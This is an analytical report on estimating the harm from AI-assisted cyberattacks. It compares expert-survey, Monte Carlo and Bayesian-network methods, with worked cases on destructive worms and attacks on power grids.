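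and its mean is α / (α + β). A curve with α = 3 and β = 7 has a mean of 30%. So does one with α = 30 and β = 70, but it is much narrower and represents a more confident specialist.

Numbers of attackers and amounts of damage can be larger than 1, so they are modeled with a stretched version of the beta distribution called the PERT distribution. If a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest, its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. For a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 900, the mean is 300, well above the most likely value because of the long upper tail.

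Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates using repeated random draws instead of difficult algebra. The computer picks a specialist at random, with each equally likely, then draws a value for each factor from that person's curves and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. If a tenth of the results exceed $1 billion, the analyst reports a 10% probability that expected yearly harm is above $1 billion.

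Each expected total is a guess at the long-run average, not the result of a simulated year. An attack that costs $100 billion once a century has the same average as one that costs $1 billion every year, so the calculation treats them as equal. This is a serious gap for catastrophic harm. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates the total where rare, extreme losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

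### Results from the nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It predates Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, so it is now out of date. The higher level was a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the lower level, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. At the higher level, it was well above the lower-level estimates. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase from 2025 systems. The simulated specialists attributed this to AI's skill at writing personalised messages and gathering information about targets. There was otherwise no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

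The size of the estimated increase depends heavily on who estimates it. For ransomware against small firms, the human panel's estimate was much larger than the simulated panel's, in places more than ten times as large. A minority of very high values pulled the human average above at least three quarters of the individual draws. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them for criticism. The direction of the results and the comparisons between scenarios are somewhat safer to use, but eight of the nine models still rest on simulated judgement.

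Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, but the fall may be partly an artefact of how the simulated specialists set their ranges. They argued that 2025 systems would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. In the PERT example above, narrowing the range to 150 to 250 while keeping the most likely value at 200 cuts the mean from 300 to 200.

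Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to find out how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own growth. In the invented ransomware example, the chance of success accounts for 41% of the rise, attempts per attacker for 22%, and the number of attackers and the damage for 18% each. No factor dominated across the nine real models. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated specialists attributed to the greater risk of arrest and shortages of infrastructure.

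Some assumptions raise the estimates, namely that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, as if it had no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Others lower them, such as leaving out unlisted routes and extreme losses. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack requires four steps, and each succeeds 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the others, the chance that all four succeed is

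0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%, about 37 times as high. Both answers are consistent with the same four estimates.

The second case is a real possibility for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They report that most current risk models still assume independence, and that the assumption "is rarely justified".

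Multiplication itself is not the mistake. The following rule holds whether or not the steps are linked:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If the steps always succeed or fail together, the four terms are 30%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given success at the one before, so their method can in principle reach the right answer. It gives the wrong answer if a specialist ignores the condition and says 30% every time. Asking only about the previous step is also a shortcut, which is safe if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. Real attacks do not always follow the listed order and may repeat a step.

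The effect of assuming independence is easier to see between the four main factors. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI is of little use, and 100 attackers each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success. In the other, it is very useful, and 300 attackers each make one attempt with a 3% chance. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average chance of success (2%) gives four successes. The true average is five, because the future with more attackers is also the one in which each attack is more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues accept that more people would probably attack if the odds of success improved, and that their models leave this out. Multiplying averages can also overestimate risk, since firms that suffer heavy losses may spend more on defence.

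Modelers leave such links out mostly because estimating them takes so much work. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be linked, which is 10 pairs for five factors and 45 for ten, and few specialists know both AI and security well enough to estimate them. In their review, Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, add that the estimated links may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

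Murray and colleagues also reply that their models do not treat the steps as fully independent. Several steps share a cause because they depend on the same benchmark score, and each simulation run uses one specialist's estimates throughout, so one person's high estimates stay together. They considered copulas, which link probability distributions mathematically, but left them out of a first version for simplicity.

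This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it gives no reason to think the missing links are small. An analyst who cannot estimate them can still calculate the result with no linkage and with complete linkage. If the two results are as far apart as 0.8% and 30%, a single figure between them would be falsely precise.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which influence which. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The SaferAI models are sparse Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes richer ones, in which attackers, defenders and AI capabilities are all connected nodes.

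The four-step attack shows what a shared node can do. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker's AI model is highly capable. With a capable model each step succeeds 55% of the time, and with a weak one 5%. Each step still succeeds 30% of the time overall. The chance of completing all four is now

0.5 × 0.55⁴ + 0.5 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 4.6%,

almost six times the figure for independent steps. The network also works backwards. If the first step succeeds, the probability that the model is capable rises from 50% to about 92%, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 30% to about 51%.

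Jackson and colleagues want to use such networks to judge when a risk has crossed a limit. They criticise AI companies' thresholds for relying on phrases such as "meaningful" uplift and for treating a gradual change in risk as yes-or-no. Their worked example breaks AI-assisted phishing into variables such as how credible the messages are, how often defences detect them and how quickly defenders adapt. The example illustrates only the structure and does not give a finished estimate of the risk.

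They see a particular advantage in combining different kinds of evidence. An analyst can treat a specialist's opinion as the result of a small imaginary experiment. An estimate of 30% with the weight of ten observations counts as three successes and seven failures. If six of the next ten real attempts succeed, the combined record is nine successes in 20, and the estimate moves to 45%. A more confident specialist's opinion would count as a larger experiment, so the same data would move the estimate less.

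Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, whose fixed structure is hard to update, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. Murray and colleagues, however, combine Monte Carlo simulation with a Bayesian network and take most of the distributions from judgement rather than historical data.

The main limitation of a standard network is that it cannot directly represent a feedback loop. For example, successful attacks lead firms to improve their defences, better defences lead attackers to change their methods, and the new methods succeed until the firms respond again. The computer calculates a node's probability from the nodes that point to it. In a loop, each node would depend on itself through the others, so arrows in these networks may not lead back to their starting point. Analysts can get round this by making a separate copy of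 each node for every month, so that attacks in January influence defences in February. But they must then either make new estimates for every copy or assume that nothing important changes from month to month.

A network's size is a problem even without loops. A yes-or-no node with four yes-or-no influences needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A more realistic network may therefore contain more guesses, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill in a network.

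### Shorter calculations and surveys of the total

*Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a shorter calculation. Righetti also co-wrote the worm assessment. As Murray and colleagues describe this line of work, it starts from a hypothetical finding that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Because the calculation starts from what people can do with AI's help, nobody has to guess this from a benchmark score.

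Wisakanto and colleagues also use few steps. They multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused. They place the result in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which loses detail but suits the quality of the data.

Researchers can also skip the calculation and ask people to estimate the total directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The panel included academics, policymakers, corporate risk specialists and staff of government AI safety institutes. For each risk, the experts divided probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030.

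On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carry on as they are. The four highest published averages among the five most severe risks were:

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
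| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, and the true values could lie well outside them. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

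The panel's answers depend heavily on what its members took "catastrophic" to mean. The examples were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. These differ greatly in severity. The death toll is 20,000 times the one in California's SB 53, but the financial loss is only 100 times that law's figure, and estimates already put the cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert who thought mainly of money could reach 10% without expecting anything like a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts may have imagined different routes to the same outcome.

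The categories also can't be added up, because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If all 18 described the same few events, it could be as low as 10%. Assuming independence could therefore make the risk look far too large here, whereas it made the risk look too small in the four-step attack.

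Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing the categories. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web summary of the study, goes further and argues that most established risk management frameworks would class such a probability as intolerable. That comparison assumes that an average of opinions can be used in the same way as a failure rate calculated for a reactor or an aircraft.

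A specialist who estimates the total directly, instead of multiplying factors, can allow for defenders' reactions, routes nobody has listed, and the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, all of which the SaferAI models leave out. But if one person answers 5% and another 40%, readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the strength of defences or the meaning of the question. With separate estimates for each factor, readers can see which factors are in dispute and look for evidence about them.

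Agreement between a survey and a calculation is less reassuring when the same people helped produce both, as is often the case in this field. For example, Murray, Jackson and Chin are among the MIT study's many contributing authors, most of whom took part as experts.

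## A worked case: self-propagating malware

Halstead and Righetti quantified their worm scenario by building a model that multiplies separate factors and by asking a panel to estimate the total directly. Even when they assume no further progress in AI, the panel's totals are about ten times what the record of past worms suggests. Much of that gap may come from a tiny probability of losses in the trillions of dollars.

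### What the scenario covers

Besides the worm, which spreads without the attacker having to break into each computer, three terms recur in the scenario:

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security.
- An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.
- A patch is an update that fixes a vulnerability.

Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They ask about the ability to make an "elite exploit", their term for one that works on more than ten million machines, needs no action from the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. They treat the rest of the work of making a worm as a separate, easier task.

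### Why they chose worms

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever, but the estimates of their damage, about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, rest on thin evidence. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine and estimated that firms further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out firms in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder estimate, scaled up from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy, is $2.6 billion.

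For WannaCry they found no systematic total. They multiplied its 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000, to get an upper limit of $4 billion. They also scaled up from the costs to English hospitals and got about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in that figure. The evidence for older worms is worse. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the SoBig worm's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

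The scenario's main bottleneck is also making the exploit. In April 2017 hackers published powerful exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within two months North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia in NotPetya. Those are the only worms after 2008 on the list of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use, which runs to 2023. They infer that making the exploit is harder than all the other steps combined.

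The leak is good evidence of this for states but weaker evidence for lone hackers, who had the same free access to the exploits and launched no major worm with them. They may have run out of time, since patches would have closed the opportunity within about three months. Halstead and Righetti give a lone professional who already has such an exploit only a 1–20% chance of being able to complete a worm within a year, so a substantial bottleneck would remain even if the main one were removed.

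Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers launched four to nine worms that were meant to be destructive. Then email filtering and patching improved, and the list of major attacks no longer included any by lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti think lone hackers lost the ability to launch such attacks but still had the motives, which included politics, showing off and a wish to cause damage. If so, people would quickly start using an AI model that restored the ability. Halstead and Righetti think a single advance in AI would make less difference to espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, which need a much broader set of skills.

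### From capability and willingness to expected damage

The model sorts possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i it multiplies two probabilities:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a member of the class could make and launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch it if able. The chance of at least one attack during the year is then

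P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ is an instruction to multiply the terms for all the classes together. Each term, 1 − pᵢ, is the chance that a class does not attack, so the product is the chance that none of them does. Expected damage from the first major attack is P(attack) multiplied by the damage such an attack would do.

Suppose there are two classes of attacker, with annual attack probabilities of 10% and 20%. The chance that neither attacks is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the chance of an attack is 28%. Adding the two probabilities would give 30%, because it would double-count the years in which both attack. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion a year. Now suppose that without the AI capability, the first class could not attack and the second had a 10% chance of attacking. The baseline expected damage is then $1 billion a year, and the marginal risk is the difference,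 $1.8 billion a year.

The formula assumes that the classes are independent. The events of 2017 count against that, since states from two different classes attacked within weeks of each other after the same leak. But even if the two classes in the example attacked in the same years as often as their probabilities allow, the answer would only fall from 28% to 20%. Dependence between steps can change the answer much more in a chain where every step has to succeed.

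It matters more that Halstead and Righetti assume all members of a class are equally able, so that either all of them can make a worm or none can. If lone professionals have a 5% chance of being able, and at least one of them is certain to be willing, the model gives a 5% chance of an attack. But if twenty of them are willing and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real chance depends on how far hackers using the same AI model would succeed or fail together, which nobody has measured. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that it might have been better to model the number of actors separately.

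### Who would launch a worm

The two authors and their respondents gave these median estimates of willingness over a year. The numbers of actors also come from the survey and are rough.

| Class | Number of actors | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
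| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The estimates for lone hackers are high because there are so many of them, and among a million people, somebody would probably release a destructive worm. The estimates for teams, most of which are criminal, differ more than twentyfold. Halstead and Righetti point out that criminal groups fear prosecution and, as far as anyone knows, have never released a worm they expected to cause broad destruction. Some terrorist groups might be less cautious, but no major worm has come from one.

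States have other reasons not to release a worm. It can provoke retaliation or spread back to the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. A state with a rare exploit can also use it for spying, which other governments tolerate more readily. The record for states is so short that a single event can determine the estimate. Among the most capable states, one destructive worm in 26 years gives a rate of about 4% a year.

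Disagreement about how willing teams are to attack hardly matters while few of them are able to. If their capability is 2%, a willingness of 4% gives an attack probability of about 0.1%, and a willingness of 90% gives 1.8%. If AI raised their capability to 50%, those probabilities would become 2% and 45%. Halstead and Righetti report this pattern in their results. They, the experts and the superforecasters usually arrive at totals within a factor of ten of each other, but they attribute the danger to different attackers, especially once AI has removed the capability bottleneck. A company deciding which users to keep away from a model would need to know whose attribution is right.

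### The condition and the survey

Estimating marginal risk requires a precise description of what has changed. Halstead and Righetti describe the change through an imaginary study at the end of 2025, which finds that access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individuals to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The moderately skilled individuals are the lone professionals in the table, so 25% of them would be between 2,500 and 25,000 people. The models in the study are open-weight and have no safeguards.

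Like Righetti's bioterrorism calculation, this starts from what people can do with AI rather than from a benchmark score. But it specifies the gain for only one class of actor. Respondents had to decide how much the same models would help criminal teams and states, and several said these groups would probably gain too. Respondents who gave different totals may therefore have had different AI systems in mind.

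Halstead and Righetti ran the survey as a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, though two of the experts answered only a short version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied. The second wave covered only capability and willingness, over twelve months instead of three. All the estimates of total risk come from the first wave, so the median expert estimates of total risk are based on answers from at most eight people.

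These experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report. All of them received a 16-page version without the report's own estimates. This kept them from copying the numbers, but they had still read about the worm threat model before they were asked how much elite exploits would matter. Their agreement that exploits are the bottleneck is therefore weaker support than if they had reached that view on their own. They also had no chance to discuss and revise their answers, as specialists in a Delphi study do. No one will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a condition that may never hold in the form described.

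### What the respondents expected

Survey respondents estimated the chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more, and the expected damage from all data-damaging worms that year. The starting probabilities in this table are calculated from the published increases.

| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the AI capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
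| Chance of a $10 billion attack, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Total expected damage, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | About 4.5 times |
| Total expected damage, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | About 3.3 times |

Past attacks provide a check on the middle column's starting estimates, which assume no further progress. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each cost at least $1 billion, from which Halstead and Righetti derive a base rate of about 13% a year. Only NotPetya reached $10 billion, so the rate for attacks of that size is nearer 6%, close to the superforecasters' 5% and half the experts' 12%. With only two attacks in sixteen years, though, the true rate of $1 billion attacks could be anywhere from one in 45 years to two in five years, at 90% confidence. Even that range assumes the two attacks were independent, but both came from the same leak.

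The totals fit the record much less well. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which averages less than $1 billion a year over those sixteen years. Halstead and Righetti round this to the order of $1 billion a year. The respondents expected losses of $10 billion to $15 billion a year without any further progress in AI. Halstead and Righetti don't think smaller worms could make up the difference. Worms spread exponentially, so a few very large attacks should account for most of the expected loss, but the respondents' own estimates for attacks of $10 billion or more imply only about $1 billion to $2.4 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the baseline totals are implausible and give them less weight than their other results.

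Another explanation is the small probabilities that respondents gave to the largest losses. Respondents divided their probability among bands of damage. For 2026 without further AI progress, the median expert gave a 20% chance to total losses between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $200 million to the expected total. The same group's median for losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.095%, which adds between $950 million and $9.5 billion, potentially more than half of the $15 billion. These medians were taken separately for each band, so they do not describe any one person's answer. They do show that the expected total can depend heavily on whether someone gives an unprecedented loss a probability of 0.1% or 0.01%, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart.

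The panel's estimated increases are probably more useful than its estimated levels. If the historical loss of about $1 billion a year rose three- to fivefold, the added loss would be $2 billion to $4 billion a year. The risk model's estimate of the marginal damage from the first major attack is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide intervals. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, since much of the same panel supplied both the increases and many of the model's inputs. It does suggest that when Halstead and Righetti's summary mentions "billions of dollars per year", it means the damage AI would add, and that "tens of billions of dollars" is the respondents' total for all such worms, including the baseline that they doubt.

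### Where the damage ceiling comes from

Halstead and Righetti, rather than the respondents, supplied the range for the damage from a single attack, because they saw it as a question of economics more than of hacking. They drew on insurers for the top of the range.

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) describes a fictional worldwide attack with ransomware, software that locks victims' data for ransom. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies wrote the scenario for a research project on cyber insurance whose founding members include the Lloyd's insurance market. Its three versions would cost the world economy $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion. They differ in how many of the world's devices are exposed, and victims also lose more data in the worst version. In each version, about 70% of the cost falls on infected companies and the rest on firms that deal with them. According to Lloyd's *Global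 ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, 86% of the losses in the worst version would be uninsured.

Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion from these scenarios as a rough upper limit on the damage a worm could do today. CyRiM offers less support for a limit than that suggests. It calls the scenario a stress test and "not a prediction", and says that even the $193 billion version, which it places at the 95th percentile, is not an upper bound on losses. Halstead and Righetti chose a lower figure because computer security has improved since 2017. Adjusting for that is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the adjustment should be.

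The Bashe losses come to about $2,600–2,800 per infected machine, roughly a sixth of the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya. They take this as a sign that their own figure may be too high for a very large attack, since a company that has already stopped work loses little more when further machines fail. Yet CyRiM cites a loss of $8 billion for WannaCry, twice Halstead and Righetti's upper limit. They also could not establish how some of the Bashe figures were calculated, including the multiplier for indirect losses. The comparison is looser still because the Bashe malware spreads differently from the worms in their scenario.

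The report uses several damage ranges, and each belongs with a different result:

| Damage from one attack | Where it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to about $150 billion | The authors' judgement of what a worm could do today | None of its own |
| $1 billion to $150 billion | The risk model | Marginal damage of about $1–10 billion a year from the first major attack |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | The respondents' baseline chance of a $10 billion attack | Expected damage of $2.4 billion a year (experts) or $990 million (superforecasters) |
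| No range set by the authors | The respondents' totals for all worms | $15 billion rising to $67 billion (experts), $10 billion rising to $33 billion (superforecasters) |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities this uncertain, the midpoint of the model's range is about $12 billion and the midpoint of the $10 billion to $100 billion range is about $32 billion. The two calculations could therefore differ by a factor of two or three even if they used the same probability of an attack.

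### Attackers and defenders over time

The risk model assumes that AI does not help defenders. That is a large simplification, since defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws. In a US government contest described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, though an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

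Halstead and Righetti expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. AI can help both sides find vulnerabilities faster, and it can help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches more quickly. It has less effect on how soon people install patches, and they remain unprotected until they do. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk for somewhere between two weeks and three months after its release. About six to twelve months after release, defenders may start to benefit from software that vendors checked with AI before selling it. A serious attack might also frighten companies into improving their security, as the early worms did.

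The danger in the early period depends on how quickly users patch. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users installed a patch within about 100 days. At a steady rate, that would leave about 80% still exposed after a month. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months. At the fast end of that range, about 1% of users would still be exposed after a month, and at the slow end, 46%. They found no comprehensive recent data to narrow the range. Averages also hide the organisations that patch late, which are the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

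However, patching may not always be the slowest step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue waiting for defenders to find and fix them, while the number of attackers using each one grows. In one version of the model, defenders keep attacks under control only if discovery and patching each outpace the growth in attackers. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both sides. Patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to infinite. The real number would be finite because the number of computers is limited, but the example is still a reason not to assume that faster patching alone would end the dangerous period.

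The longer term is harder to predict. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to help engineers design software with fewer flaws, but also to produce more software, and more complex software, that needs defending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hospitals, power companies and others that need reliable systems are slow to adopt AI tools that have no standard quality checks, a concern attackers don't share.

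Evidence from actual attacks has not settled whether AI is making them more frequent. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reported in October that experts blamed new models for an increase in attacks. A month later Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month*, listed incidents in more than 40 countries, but one security specialist interviewed said that the volume of attacks had been high for years and that more were now coming to light. Dozens of the countries were on the list because of a single compromised software supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI has made attacks faster and larger but that its effect on their frequency is unknown.

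### What the estimates leave out

The risk model leaves out defenders' gains, which probably makes its marginal figure too high, at least over a period as long as a year. The direct estimates may be less affected, because respondents could allow for defence, and several mentioned a "dangerous window" before defences caught up.

The model also stops at the first major attack. A second might be less likely, because companies would have improved their security, or more likely, because others would copy the first. Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model. They add that AI companies' safety policies are mainly meant to prevent sudden disasters before society has had time to respond, and that only the first attack matters for that purpose. The respondents' totals include later attacks, which is another reason they should be higher than the model's results, though hardly ten times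 higher.

Reviewers of the report suggested several kinds of worm that could do comparable damage without an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti accept that these might become feasible at a lower level of AI ability than the one they tested. A company that tested only for elite exploits could miss them. One kind they exclude is a worm that changes its own code after release. Scientific American has since described a laboratory prototype of an AI-powered worm that can learn, confined to an isolated virtual environment. Elite exploits would also be useful for espionage, but the estimates do not include the costs of espionage.

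Finally, only economic harm is counted. One published estimate puts WannaCry's cost to hospitals and specialist clinics in England at about £6 million, a tiny fraction of the worldwide total, but CyRiM records that British hospitals also had to cancel appointments and divert ambulances. Counting in dollars also gives too little weight to poorer victims. A loss that would be minor for a German company could ruin a Ukrainian one, and most of NotPetya's infections were in Ukraine.

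## A worked case: infrastructure failure

The worm estimates leave out attacks that damage physical equipment, which Halstead and Righetti consider very hard to carry out. Accounts of AI catastrophe often include such attacks anyway. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a hypothetical day in 2030 when Americans lose power, phones, flights and access to their bank accounts, while hospitals run short of backup power. The government in the scenario suspects a cyberattack, but a fault in an AI system that the utilities had installed themselves could cause much the same disruption.

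### Attack and accident

In the attack scenario, someone uses AI to help disable power, water, banking or communications. In the accident scenario, AI built into one of those services fails without anyone intending harm. The US Department of Energy separated the two in April 2024, warning, according to S&P Global, that hostile actors might use AI against the energy sector whether or not the sector used AI itself. A utility that does not install AI therefore avoids AI accidents in its own systems but can still be attacked by someone using AI.

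Both scenarios usually involve operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An OT failure may stop the water supply, whereas a company whose office computer fails loses records or time. Banking is a partial exception, since payments can fail without any machinery going wrong.

The published accounts of attacks and accidents fit the same five links:

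| Link | Attack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Someone uses AI to help disable part of a service | An AI system inside the service makes a bad prediction, takes a wrong action or stops working |
| Shared dependency | Many people rely on the same grid, water system or payment network | Many operators also rely on the same AI model or supplier |
| Spread | Other services that need the first one fail in turn | The same |
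| Recovery | Engineers repair the damage and check that the attacker is gone | Engineers find the fault and run the service without the AI, if they still can |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries and lost output | The same |

A power cut harms a hospital in the same way whether an attack or an accident caused it, so an analyst can often use one damage estimate for both scenarios but has to estimate their probabilities separately. The probability of an attack depends, as with worms, on who is able and willing to carry it out, while the probability of an accident depends on how often the AI fails and how many operators have installed the same system. Some precautions also help in only one scenario. Training a public model to refuse hackers' requests does nothing about a faulty forecasting system at a power company, whereas keeping staff who can run the equipment by hand helps in both.

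### How large an attack would have to be

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the attack scenario into use, initial harm and impact. A small group, such as a terrorist organisation, uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The attack takes a service offline or does lasting damage, leading to loss of life, economic damage or a step towards war. The paper focuses on small groups because they may fear retaliation less than states do. But its precedents for the initial harm are power cuts in Ukrainian cities and sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which it classes as state-level attacks carried out without AI. The scenario therefore depends on AI giving a small group the ability to carry out attacks like those.

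GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in economic damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

A rough calculation supports this. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes to a Russian military unit, left more than 200,000 people without power for several hours. Assuming six hours, they lost about 50,000 person-days of electricity. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 700 million person-days, about 14,000 times as many.

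Murray and colleagues devote one of their nine cyber models to a smaller attack on the US grid, in which about a million customers lose power. They assign even this attack to "leading cyber-capable institutions", the second-highest of five attacker tiers. An operation in that tier is roughly what a hundred specialists could do in a year with up to $10 million and state backing.

GovAI considered two ways an attack could cause $100 billion in harm: physical damage to important equipment, and a cascading blackout that the attacker starts and sustains. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The limiting factor is the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A high score on a test of exploit writing, the main bottleneck for worms, would therefore be much weaker evidence about the risk of a regional blackout than about the risk of a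 worm.

GovAI also concludes that a model that could bring unskilled attackers up to this level would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. It adds that the most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. Making the attack easier for them therefore has an unclear effect on risk.

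In January 2026, power failed in Caracas while US forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An article from Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to manipulation of the systems that control the flow of electricity. If that account is right, a state used the ability to cause a blackout this way as part of a military operation it had already decided on, which is consistent with the point about conflict.

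### What Stuxnet cost

Halstead and Righetti think attacks on infrastructure need a wider set of skills than worms that damage data. Stuxnet, a worm they attribute to the United States and Israel, supports this view. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and may have delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by several months. Halstead and Righetti put the price of the code somewhere in the millions or tens of millions of dollars. They put the full operation, which also involved human intelligence work and mock centrifuges for tests, at $1 billion to $2 billion.

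On those figures, the code made up less than a tenth of the operation's cost, so an AI model that wrote it for free would have saved little. Halstead and Righetti add that a data-damaging worm costs several orders of magnitude less than the full operation.

The total has a weak source, however. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, it comes from a remark that Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, reportedly made to someone who then spoke to the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. SecurityWeek gives it as the cost of developing Stuxnet, not of the operation as a whole. Two security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the amount. If most of the money did go on the malware, the comparison would be much weaker.

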